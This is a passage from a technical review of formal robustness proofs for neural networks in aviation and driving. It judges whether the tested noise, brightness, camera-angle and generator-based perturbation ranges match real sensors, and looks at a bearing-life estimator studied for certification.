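Even so, a classifier with no special tolerance for changes in light could show such a gap. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of its 1,024 pixels a weight of size w with a random sign. The worst noise of size ε shifts every pixel in the harmful direction and moves the score by 1,024wε. A brightness shift of the same size moves the score by only about 32wε, because most of the weights cancel. This classifier would tolerate brightness changes about 32 times as large as worst-case noise, and the Airbus results are compatible with that ratio.

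As with the CIFAR-10 pictures, brightness can do more harm than random noise. Independent errors distributed uniformly between −ε and ε give the linear classifier's score a standard deviation of only about 18wε. The Airbus result therefore concerns noise deliberately chosen to change the class. Elboher and colleagues did not measure how often random noise changes it.

The paper's claim that brightness has only a minor effect on the outcome is true without noise, but at noise 0.05, a brightness change of up to 0.4 reduces the number of proofs from 235 to 69.

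The contrast levels are on a different scale from the brightness levels. At γ = 0.1, a white pixel changes by 0.074 and a pixel at the mean grey level does not change. Equal numbers for brightness and contrast therefore do not mean equally large changes, so the team's finding of "similar robustness" to the two is hard to interpret.

### What a camera's data sheet would give

The smallest noise level tested, 0.05, equals about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit picture. Elboher and colleagues do not explain their choice of ranges, which are round numbers and do not appear to come from a particular camera. A camera's data sheet would be a better starting point for choosing them.

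The European Machine Vision Association publishes a standard for measuring camera noise. In this standard, EMVA (2021) models a pixel as a counter of electrons that light releases in the sensor. Read noise comes from the electronics and is the same at every brightness. Shot noise occurs because light arrives in random portions, and its variance equals the mean number of electrons, so it grows with the signal. Rounding to whole steps adds an error with a variance of 1/12 of a squared step. Measured in electrons,

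noise variance = (read noise)² + mean number of electrons + (electrons per step)²/12.

According to Matrix Vision's *EMVA 1288 Data Sheet m0945* (2021), one industrial camera tested in green light has a read noise of 2.21 electrons and pixels that saturate at 10,425 electrons. If the 8-bit scale ends at saturation, one step is 41 electrons and the rounding error has a standard deviation of 12 electrons.

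| Pixel value | Mean number of electrons | Shot noise (electrons) | Total noise (electrons) | Total noise (0 to 1 scale) | Total noise (8-bit steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0.0012 | 0.3 |
| 0.26 | 2,695 | 52 | 53 | 0.0051 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 5,213 | 72 | 73 | 0.0070 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10,425 | 102 | 103 | 0.0099 | 2.5 |

A box for 1,024 pixels needs a half-width of about 4.5 standard deviations to contain all the errors 99% of the time. For this camera, that half-width is 0.044 for a white pixel and 0.023 for one of average brightness. Using a single ε for all pixels makes the box wider than necessary for dark pixels, which have little noise.

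Shrinking the picture reduces the noise further, as *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) also derives mathematically. If each new pixel is the average of 7 by 7 original pixels, random noise falls by a factor of seven. The half-widths drop to 0.006 for a white pixel and 0.003 for an average one, roughly an eighth and a fifteenth of the lowest noise level tested. The study tested no level between 0 and 0.05, so for a camera like this in good light, it shows only that at least 21% of the pictures are robust to the sensor noise. Queries at 0.005 and 0.01 would be far more informative than those at 0.15 and 0.2.

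In poor light the tested levels look more realistic. If the camera amplifies its signal by 24 decibels, a factor of about 16, a pixel reaches the top of its scale at only 658 electrons. The noise in a white pixel is then about 0.039, and the half-width is 0.18 before shrinking and 0.025 after. *Rawgment* (2022) supports using the noise model at such settings. It calibrated a sensor at gains of 6, 12 and 24 decibels, and the noise variance rose almost linearly with the signal at each gain.

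The amount of noise also depends on the camera. The cameras in Basler's *EMVA Data Overview* that use ordinary silicon sensors saturate at 2,800 to 33,800 electrons, so the shot noise of a white pixel ranges from 1.9% of full scale down to 0.5%.

Part of a camera's error is bias rather than random noise. According to the Matrix Vision data sheet, pixels differ by about 1% in their sensitivity to green light. The EMVA model also assumes independent noise in unprocessed pictures. Noise reduction, sharpening and JPEG compression all break this assumption.

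### Exposure is not a brightness shift

According to the EMVA model, the signal above the dark level is proportional to exposure time. Changing the exposure therefore multiplies pixel values, whereas the brightness shift in the Airbus study adds a constant. An increase of a third of a stop, a common step on cameras, multiplies the light by 1.26. It turns pixels of 0.1 and 0.7 into 0.13 and 0.88, which adding the same constant to both pixels cannot do.

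The contrast formula can describe this change if μ is the sensor's dark level instead of the mean grey level. With a dark level of 0, each new pixel value is c times the old one, and γ = 0.26 covers a third of a stop in either direction. This holds only for a camera whose output is proportional to the light.

Large changes also push pixels beyond black or white. *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data* (2018) includes this saturation in its exposure model, but the formulas in the Airbus study have no limits at 0 and 1. A brightness shift of −0.3 would give an average pixel a value of −0.04, where a real camera would record 0 and lose detail. The proofs at brightness 0.3 and above therefore cover many pictures that cannot exist, and omit the clipped ones that can. The layer could include clipping, because

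clipped value = max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1),

where z is the value before clipping. This takes two extra ReLU units per pixel, and the verifier would probably need more time.

### Finding the runway

A second study from Airbus, with the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, tested much smaller changes. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) developed a method, now called VerifIoU, for networks that draw a box around a runway. They measured the quality of the box by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. If both boxes are 10 pixels wide and 7 high, and one is shifted sideways by a pixel, the IoU is 63/77, or about 0.82. They aimed to prove that the IoU stays at or above 0.5.

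First, an existing verifier finds a range for each of the box's four coordinates. VerifIoU then finds the lowest IoU that these ranges allow. The IoU rises whenever a coordinate moves toward its correct value, so it is lowest when every coordinate is at an end of its range. Only 16 combinations therefore need checking. At noise 0.0004, VerifIoU verified 97.2% of the runway boxes. Ordinary interval arithmetic verified only 25.0%, because it doesn't account for the shared area and the total area depending on the same coordinates.

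The study used 40 synthetic colour pictures of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather. The share of cases proved robust fell to 27.8% at a noise level of 0.0008, but was still 66.7% at a brightness change of 0.008.

Along one landing approach, a brightness change of 0.002 barely affected the predicted box when the aircraft was near the runway, but the guaranteed IoU fell to 0.34 when it was far away. This is partly because the runway looks smaller from a distance, so a one-pixel error matters more. Such an error lowers the IoU to 0.82 in the 10 by 7 pixel example, but only to 0.94 for a box of 32 by 22 pixels. The verifier is also incomplete, so the true worst-case IoU may be higher than 0.34.

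### Noise levels of 10⁻⁸

To estimate an aircraft's position, one network finds the runway and a second then locates precise points on it. For the second stage, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues used results for a Boeing network from *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023). That study proved the network robust on all 20 pictures at noise of 10⁻⁸. At 10⁻³, it proved robustness on none, found counterexamples for 8 and ran out of time on 12. The first stage tolerated noise of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues gave the smaller value, 10⁻⁸, as the limit for both stages together.

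They call this combination naive, and it is not a proof. The second network receives an image cropped around the first network's box. If noise moves that box by a pixel, the crop changes by far more than 10⁻⁸. The first proof allows such movement because it only requires an IoU of 0.5.

Boeing's network takes 112 by 112 pixel greyscale images and has about 1.6 million non-linear elements. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues chose the noise levels to bracket the change from proofs to counterexamples, not to match the noise of a real camera. They tested nothing between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³, so the network may be robust to noise well above 10⁻⁸. Their property is also strict because it requires each of 16 points to stay on the same pixel, although a shift of one pixel might hardly affect the estimated position.

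They do not state the scale of the pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1, one 8-bit step is 1/255, or about 0.004, and 10⁻⁸ is less than three millionths of a step. On a scale from 0 to 255, it would be an even smaller fraction of a step. The table assumes the 0 to 1 scale. It also includes a Boeing classifier of vehicles and people from *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, by Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues.

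| Network | Values per picture | Noise level | In 8-bit steps | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus, objects while taxiing | 1,024 | 0.05 | 13 | 21% |
| Boeing, vehicles and people | 195,075 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 30% |
| Airbus, runway detection | 196,608 | 0.0006 | 0.15 | 75% |
| Boeing, points on the runway | 12,544 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.000003 | 100% |

Only the taxiing study tested noise well above the level of a good camera. For the other networks, most proofs fail before the noise reaches a single step. The failure to state where tested ranges come from is part of a wider pattern. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a collection of runway pictures, notes that studies of vision-based landing rarely describe their operational design domain in detail.

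### Proofs below the rounding step

If a camera delivers 8-bit pictures straight to the network, the original is the only picture in a box with a radius below 1/255 that the camera can produce, so running the network once on it gives the same information as the proof.

Shrinking the picture creates pixel values between the steps. Each pixel in Boeing's small pictures covers about 990 pixels of the original. If the program averages them, a change of one step in one original pixel changes the result by about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is still 400 times the radius of the proof. The larger radius of 2 × 10⁻⁴ contains some altered pictures, but real noise affects all the pixels and will almost never stay that small in all of them.

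Ordinary 32-bit numbers above 0.25 are at least 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so adding a disturbance of 10⁻⁸ to a pixel value in that range leaves the stored value unchanged. The rounding errors inside the network, which Szász and colleagues exploited, can also be larger than the disturbance in the proof.

Such a proof therefore provides practically no evidence about sensor noise. It does show that a verifier can handle a network of this size, which was Boeing's and Imperial College's main technical advance. The counterexamples at 10⁻³ are more useful to an engineer, because downscaled images can contain changes of a quarter of a step.

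Boeing's results for small patches are also closer to real conditions. Every picture had a robustness proof at a radius of 0.01, or 2.6 steps, when noise could affect only a neighbourhood of size 2 around each point, but no picture had one when the neighbourhood size was 64.

### Weather and light

Elboher and colleagues find it "somehow reassuring" that their classifier copes better with changes in brightness and contrast than with noise. They argue that engineers can reduce sensor noise and learn a camera's characteristics, whereas weather, time of day and scenery vary endlessly. Sensor noise is indeed easier to specify, as the data sheet shows. But the result is reassuring only for light that changes by the same amount in every pixel.

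A shadow darkens part of the picture and adds an edge that the network could mistake for an object. If it halves the light on a pixel with value 0.4, the pixel changes by 0.2. The noise box of that size contains this shadow whatever its shape, but only 2 of the 1,097 pictures have a proof for that box. The extra-input method would work better for a shadow of known shape and position. One input sets the depth of the shadow, and fixed weights determine which pixels it darkens. The proof then covers every depth up to the chosen limit, but only for that shape and position.

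Glare from a low sun can turn part of the picture white and hide the object completely, and then no network can recover the class from that picture alone. Raindrops on the lens distort and blur the scene, so each pixel depends on its neighbours in a way that changes in brightness and contrast do not describe. Like a scratch on the lens, raindrops can also cause the same mistake in many successive pictures.

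## Camera movement and generated images: proofs over physical causes

The extra-input method for brightness works because a single number determines the change in every pixel. Many other changes have a simple cause but a complicated effect on the pixels. If turning the camera by about a degree shifts a 32 by 32 picture by half a pixel, a sharp vertical edge between black and white changes 32 pixels by 0.5 each. That is a Euclidean distance of 2.8, well beyond what most certificates cover. An engineer who knows the limits on the angle can instead calculate which pictures the angles within those limits produce and prove the property for those pictures.

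A geometric formula can produce some of these pictures. No such formula exists for weather or a whole street scene, so researchers train a second network to generate those pictures.

### From a camera angle to pixel values

In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), Durand, Gariel and colleagues, from Joby Aviation and Safe Intelligence, used the geometry of flat scenes. A runway or a traffic sign looks different from two camera positions, but a formula called a homography converts one view into the other. It keeps straight lines straight and includes perspective, so parallel runway edges can converge. The method has five steps:

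1. Choose the range of a camera movement, such as a turn to the side (yaw) of 0° to 5°.
2. For each pixel of the new picture, calculate which point of the original picture it now shows. Its brightness is a weighted average of the four original pixels around that point.
3. This brightness is a curve over the angle. Divide the range in two, sample the curve in each part, and fit one straight line below the samples and one above them.
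4. Move the lines outward until the curve provably cannot cross them.
5. Give the lines for all pixels to a verifier, with the angle as their common input.

For yaw, the second step is simple trigonometry. If a pixel lies a pixels to the side of the centre and the focal length is f pixels, a turn by the angle ψ makes it show the point at a horizontal distance of

f × tan(arctan(a/f) + ψ)

from the centre of the original picture. A picture 32 pixels wide with a 60° field of view has a focal length of 27.7 pixels. A turn of 1° then shifts the scene by 0.48 pixels at the centre and by 0.64 at the edge.

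The fourth step is necessary because the curve could cross a line between two samples. It uses a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how steeply a function can rise or fall. Suppose a lower line lies 0.004 above the curve at one angle and touches it at another angle 0.1° away, and the gap can change by at most 0.1 per degree. Between the two angles, the gap is at most

½ × (0.004 + 0 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.007.

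If this limit is too far above the largest gap found so far, the program divides the interval and checks again. It then lowers the line by the largest gap found plus a tolerance, which was 0.01 in the tests on competition networks.

Because all the lines depend on the same angle, the verifier cannot freely combine one pixel's brightness at 1° with another's at 4°, as it could in an ordinary box. Durand and colleagues adapted VENUS, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, to accept such lines. The adapted verifier is complete only for the set of images between the lines. This set is somewhat larger than the set of real views, so a proof may fail because of an image the camera could never take.

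### Proofs for digits, traffic signs and runways

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 pictures from each of three datasets. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each network classifies correctly throughout the range of movement.

| Camera movement | Range | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilt to the side) | 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
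| Pitch (tilt up or down) | 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (turn to the side) | 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward | 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The share of digits with a robustness proof falls from 76% for a yaw of up to 1° to 57% for up to 3°, 25% for up to 5° and 0% for up to 10°. Robustness is easier to prove for roll and sideways movement, probably because they only rotate or slant the picture, and developers often include such changes in training. The zeros for traffic signs are less conclusive because 178 of those queries ran out of time.

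The distances are harder to interpret than the angles. For a level camera, the effect of a sideways or vertical movement depends on its size relative to the camera's height above the flat scene. A distance in metres therefore means little for an image of a handwritten digit, which has no real camera height.

Turning a camera also brings new parts of the scene into view, which the program has to fill in. When it filled them with black, 34% of the CIFAR-10 pictures had a robustness proof for a yaw of up to 2.5°. The share rose to 42% when it mirrored the edge of the picture instead, so some of the failures come from the black border rather than the movement.

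The runway classifier is closer to a real use, since detecting whether a runway is visible could help a pilot choose between continuing an approach and going around. Durand and colleagues trained it on 32-by-32-pixel pictures, including versions rotated by up to 10°, and it classified about 91% of the test pictures correctly. Of the correctly classified pictures they sampled for verification, only 16% had a proof for movements of up to 10 cm, and only 1% had one for rotations of up to 1°.

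The 10 cm result is surprising because, for a level camera 100 m above the ground, moving 10 cm sideways shifts even the bottom row of the picture by only 0.016 pixels. The tolerance in the fourth step is a likely explanation. If it was again 0.01, the set between the lines allows noise of about 0.01, or 2.6 brightness steps, in most pixels. Proofs for the aircraft networks in the previous section often failed at lower noise than this. The classifier may therefore have failed because of the tolerance rather than the movement. Repeating the test with a tolerance of 0.001 would show which, but it would take more computing, and calculating the lines for one CIFAR-10 picture already took about half an hour.

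### Setting the range from a mounting tolerance

Unlike a noise radius, an angle can come directly from an engineering drawing. Suppose a bracket holds the camera within 0.3° of its intended roll angle, and software levels each picture using an attitude sensor whose random error has a standard deviation of 0.1°. With the half-width b + kσ from the blood tests and k = 3, the remaining roll error is at most

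0.3° + 3 × 0.1° = 0.6°

in either direction, at least 99.7% of the time. The engineer would then ask for a proof from −0.6° to 0.6°. In a 32 by 32 picture, this range moves the corners by up to 0.24 pixels.

A range of angles also keeps its coverage much better than a noise box. If errors in roll, pitch and yaw are independent, all three stay within three standard deviations 99.2% of the time, whereas a box for 1,024 noisy pixels must extend to about 4.5 standard deviations for similar coverage. But Durand and colleagues varied only one movement at a time. A real bracket can be off in all three angles at once, and a proof for the combination would need more lines and more time.

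Unlike the other part of the 0.6°, the bracket's error is a bias, so if it causes a mistake, the aircraft could repeat that mistake on every approach. A technician can measure this error after installation. If the measurement is accurate to 0.05°, the range shrinks to 0.35° in either direction.

The method assumes a known lens. If the camera changes position, it also assumes a flat scene in which no object hides another. A pure rotation about the lens needs neither of these extra assumptions, because it does not change which objects hide others. The angle results therefore extend to hangars and trees, while the 10 cm result holds only for the ground plane.

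### Steering an aircraft with generated pictures

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) used a generator to verify a whole control loop. A camera on the wing of a small aircraft films the runway as it taxis at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's heading error and distance from the centre line, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle.

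Two numbers, position and heading, describe the aircraft's state, but a picture has many more. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the study reduced the original colour pictures from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 grey ones. That still leaves 128 pixel values, too many to divide the space of possible pictures into cells.

The generator removes this problem. It takes the position, the heading and two further numbers, called latent variables, and returns a picture. The latent variables account for differences between pictures taken from the same position and heading, such as where the dashes of the centre line appear. The team trained the generator on 10,000 flight simulator pictures, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. They used adversarial training, which trains a second network to distinguish generated pictures from simulator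 pictures, and trains the generator to produce pictures that the second network mistakes for simulator pictures. They then trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate the generator, because most verifiers cannot handle the original design.

The generator and the controller, connected in sequence, form a single network with four inputs. Katz, Corso and colleagues divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. They then used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach from there in the next time step.

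By repeating this step, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if its heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 m of the centre line and within 10° of the right heading, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge pointing outward, where it probably has no time to turn.

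This result is more useful than a certificate for a single picture because the actual danger is leaving the runway. It also allows some estimates to be inaccurate, as long as the errors never combine to produce a dangerous path.

### Testing the generator

The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, so the proof can hold even if the controller fails on other images. If the generator also produces unrealistic images, the controller may fail on them and prevent a proof that would hold for realistic ones. Katz, Corso and colleagues found unrealistic images at the edges of the latent range after their first verification runs, and cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8.

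The check for missing pictures used a verifier to find, for each training picture, the closest picture that the generator can produce for the same position and heading. The generator's recall is the share of training pictures that are within a chosen distance of their closest generated picture. This check exposed one failed version of the generator, which left out large parts of the centre-line dashes. A proof with that version could have succeeded without covering much of what the camera sees.

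Even with good recall, the closest generated picture is almost never identical to the real one, so a proof over generated pictures usually doesn't cover the real picture itself. A Euclidean distance of 1 between them could mean that a single pixel changes from white to black, or that each of 128 pixels changes by 0.088, which is 23 brightness steps. A proof could cover the real pictures if it included a ball around every generated picture, with a radius equal to the greatest distance from a real picture to its closest generated one. Katz, Corso and colleagues left combining generated pictures with noise to future work. This may be difficult, because the aircraft networks in the previous section rarely had proofs at 13 brightness steps.

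Their test also used the same pictures as the training. It therefore gives no information about another runway, rain or evening light.

### Learned fog and slanted digits

A generator can also alter existing pictures. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained generators on pairs of clean and altered pictures. Given a clean picture x and a latent vector, each generator G returns an altered version. The perturbation set is

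{G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ},

where μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the latent vector that the generator has learned for x. If z is zero, the result is a typical alteration, such as average fog. The limit δ sets how far the alteration may differ from that. This method needs no distance between whole distributions, unlike the bound of Gokavarapu and colleagues, but it does need examples of the shift.

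These generators end with an S-shaped function that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Verifiers enclose this function between straight lines, which can produce false counterexamples. Wu and colleagues tighten the lines around each false counterexample and try again. For one pair of networks, this raised the average provable δ for slanted digits from 0.139 to 0.157. For fog on CIFAR-10, the average rose from 0.273 to 0.287.

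They then tested ordinary classifiers on 100 correctly classified pictures for each shift, with a limit of 20 minutes per picture. For some of the shifts, the table shows how many pictures had a proof.

| Dataset and shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, slant | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
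| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

The proofs for 84 of 100 foggy pictures each cover only a small set of fog variations. The generator treats z as normally distributed, so with a single latent number, δ = 0.1 covers only 8% of the generator's fog distribution, and δ = 0.5 covers 38%. Coverage is lower still with more latent numbers. δ also has no physical unit, and the amount of change it allows depends on the generator and the picture, so 84 for fog and 97 for brightness do not show that fog is the harder condition.

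A second experiment compared training methods on slanted digits, using 500 correctly classified pictures for each network.

| Training | Accuracy on slanted digits | Proved at δ = 0.05 | Proved at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| For features that stay constant across conditions | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| On attacks | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| On generated slanted digits | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

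Training on the expected shift helped most. The second and third networks have almost the same accuracy, but the third has twice the share of proofs at δ = 0.1. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. The order of the first two networks also reverses between the two values of δ, so testing only one value would have been misleading.

Whether the sets include images of real fog depends on the generator. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem by Wong and Kolter that, if training succeeds well enough, nearly every altered picture lies within a small distance β of a generated one with a latent vector of length at most α. To use this result, the proof would have to hold for δ = α and for extra noise of size β. The experiments do not show that either condition is met. The altered pictures also came from a program that simulates fog, so even a perfect generator would reproduce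 only simulated fog.

When a proof fails, the verifier returns a picture that the classifier gets wrong, and this picture can be used to check the generator. Wu and colleagues suggest having a person look at it. If it shows a plausible truck in fog, the classifier needs more training, but if it shows a meaningless smear, the generator needs more training. This check cannot find pictures that the generator fails to produce.

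Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), includes the study as a chapter. The slanted-digit problem also became a competition benchmark, described in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

### World models for emergency braking

Newer studies call the generator a world model and design it for verification from the start. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the latent variables, so each physical state gives exactly one picture. They also trained the model to reproduce the pixels that affect the controller most, and to generate pictures that make the controller act as it would on the real ones.

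On a simulated braking system and three standard control tasks, this model's squared pixel error was 3 to 17 times lower than that of an adversarially trained generator. The proved range for how well the system meets its safety requirement was 2 to 69 times narrower. But part of this gain comes from leaving out variation in the images. A car's camera 20 m from an obstacle records different images at noon and at dusk, and a model that generates one image per distance cannot represent both.

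Training the model with the controller also risks fitting it to that controller instead of the camera. When Geng and colleagues gave the controller's actions a very large weight, the squared pixel error rose by a factor of 3 to 11, yet the simulated paths stayed accurate. They note this risk and chose a small weight to limit it. A developer who retrains the controller should test the model again, because pixels that the old controller ignored may matter to the new one.

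Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, reintroduced variation in a form that engineers can interpret. Their colour model generates images from the distance to an obstacle and the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. A proof over this range of sun heights covers a stated physical condition, unlike one over latent numbers between −0.8 and 0.8. They trained the model on 150 simulated drives and tested its images on 50 others.

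The safety requirement is that the car stops before it hits the obstacle. Akinwande and colleagues divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. They first used simulation to search each cell for a crash, then tried to prove that the cells where they found none were safe. They did this for both their colour model and an older, adversarially trained generator of greyscale images.

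| Generator | Typical pixel error (8-bit steps) | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older generator, grey | 47 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour | 30 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

An earlier method left 3,868 cells of the grey problem undecided. Nearly all the undecided cells of the colour problem are ones the team had not yet analysed after 550 hours of computation on a graphics processor.

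Most of the crashes result from the car's limited braking rather than from vision errors. The car can decelerate at 7.93 m/s² at most, so it needs 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. By this calculation, about 31% of the starting conditions lead to a crash even with perfect vision, and these account for roughly nine tenths of the cells with a crash.

The pixel errors are the weaker part of the result. A typical error of 30 steps is far larger than the noise for which image networks usually have proofs, so those proofs would not cover the difference between generated and simulated pictures. A large pixel error in the background may be harmless, but only tests of the controller can show this. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera, and all their pictures come from a simulator.

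The choice of network also involves a trade-off between accuracy and how much can be proved safe. The small convolutional network used to estimate distance had an average error of 0.38 m. A larger network with a newer design had an error of only 0.17 m, but ten hours of computing proved just 10 cells safe with it, compared with 120 for the small one.

### Generators built from known geometry

A network that models the camera needs no training if the camera and the object are known exactly. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) expresses the projection of a runway's two border lines as a neural network with weights calculated from the camera's dimensions. A verifier can then find every pixel that the runway could occupy for a given range of aircraft positions, and a filter deletes the rest. A separate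 network estimates the aircraft's position. If the estimate is outside the range of positions that fits the filtered image, the system replaces it with the centre of that range.

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends the approach to any flat object made of polygons, such as a stop sign. It uses the generated pictures to train a network that estimates the camera's position and angles with a guaranteed limit on the error.

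The guarantee from Santa Cruz and colleagues has three conditions that an engineer can examine. The whole object must be in view, clearly different camera positions must produce different pictures, and the camera's picture may differ from the generated one only within a stated allowance for wrong pixels. A symmetrical sign can violate the second condition because it looks the same after some rotations, so they exclude those angles.

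The pictures contain only black and white pixels, which suits the event cameras used in the experiments because these cameras record changes in brightness instead of ordinary images. Fog or glare could still remove part of the sign and exceed the allowance. The approach matches the camera well but leaves out most of the scene, so it can model a sign or a runway edge but not a street with pedestrians.

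### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to AI systems in general. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings, with a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that proves the system meets it. Every guarantee therefore holds relative to the world model. The main objection is that nobody can model the physical world, let alone human behaviour, accurately enough for such a proof to mean much. Supporters reply that the model can give a range of outcomes wide enough to include the true one, that it can be limited to a narrow task, and that the system can switch to a safe fallback when observations don't match the model. The camera studies support this reply for a bracket angle or a stop sign, where the range can be derived from geometry and measurement.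 For street scenes they support the objection so far, since even a model of one simulated town with a single lighting variable has large errors. Widening the model's range to include those errors would make the proofs much harder, and a fallback helps only if the system detects the mismatch in time to brake.

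## An aircraft bearing monitor: who sets the size of the perturbation

A proof about an aircraft component helps get it certified only if the regulator accepts the set of inputs that the proof covers. In the ForMuLA project (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace studied how such proofs could support certification. Their April 2023 report uses the example of a convolutional network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing.

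The network takes a time window of condition indicators, which are numbers calculated from sensor readings to track wear. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. They replace a good bearing if the estimate is too low, and may leave a worn one in the aircraft if it is too high.

### Stability and monotonicity

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, turned requirements for this estimator into properties that a verifier can check. The two main ones are stability and monotonicity. Write f(x) for the estimated life at the input x. In its usual form, stability at x with input limits δⱼ and output limit ε means that

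for every x′ with |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ δⱼ for each input j: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε.

Inputs that may not vary have a δⱼ of zero. Monotonicity reflects the fact that bearings do not heal. If higher indicators mean more damage, then raising them must not raise the estimate:

for every x′ with xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ xⱼ + sⱼ for each input j: f(x′) ≤ f(x),

where sⱼ is the largest shift considered.

Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, turned the estimator into a public test problem that is now part of the verification competition. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 version, which has three networks of different sizes. A script picks random test inputs and creates a property around each one. For stability, which the competition calls robustness, between 2 and 16 inputs may change by 5% to 40%. For monotonicity, the shifts are 5% to 20%.

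The description gives no sensor data for these percentages and does not specify what they are percentages of. A range from 5% to 40% looks more like a way to vary the difficulty for verifiers than an estimate of sensor error. That is reasonable for a competition, but then a successful proof at 5% provides little information about the bearing sensors.

The proof also lets only 16 inputs vary. Suppose one indicator appears at 20 time steps in the window. A miscalibrated sensor shifts all 20 values, so the proof doesn't cover that error, however small the shift.

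Monotonicity could be more useful than stability for a biased sensor. If each indicator may be off by up to δ, raising every reading by δ gives values that are at or above the true ones by no more than 2δ. If a verifier has proved that lowering any of these raised readings by up to 2δ never lowers the estimate, then the true values can't give a lower estimate than the raised readings do. Maintenance staff could run the network once more on the raised readings and plan with that cautious estimate. They would need to know δ but not how the errors are distributed or correlated.

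As with the robustness proofs for classifiers, neither property requires the estimate to be correct. The benchmark therefore also contains "if-then" properties, which require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges. Of the three kinds of property, only these cover a region chosen for its meaning rather than the area around a test input.

### From every input to the test points

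An engineer would like to know that the estimator is stable everywhere. The global property is

for every x in the operating range and every x′ close to x: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε.

Here both x and x′ vary, so the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once. For a network with n ReLU units, this means up to 4ⁿ on-off cases instead of 2ⁿ, and a much larger set of inputs. At a fixed test point, f(x) is a known number, so one copy is enough.

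Kirov and colleagues therefore replaced each global property with local ones at the points of the test dataset, to use existing tools efficiently. The tools' common file format also suited local properties better, because its first version, according to Ladner and colleagues, could not describe a property that applies the same network twice. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can describe such properties.

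The local proofs leave gaps. For example, if a single indicator has test points at 1.0 and 1.2, and each has a proof for changes of up to 5%, the proofs cover 0.95 to 1.05 and 1.14 to 1.26. Between 1.05 and 1.14, the estimate could jump by any amount. Within one range, the estimates for two inputs can also differ by up to 2ε, because each proof only limits how far an estimate can be from the one at the centre to ε.

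With more inputs, the gaps take up nearly all the space. If each box spans a tenth of each input's range, 1,000 boxes could fill the whole space with three inputs, but at most one ten-millionth of it with ten. Real bearing data occupy only a small part of that space, so this fraction exaggerates the problem, but the proofs don't establish by how much. Kirov and colleagues leave mathematical bounds on the approximation, and evidence that it works, to future work.

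A statistical argument can replace some of the missing proof. If the property is proved for each of 1,000 randomly chosen test points, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of new inputs from the same source lack it.

To reach a verdict on each test point, Kirov and colleagues combined abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes interval and line bounds, with a search for counterexamples by simulation. They report that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable.

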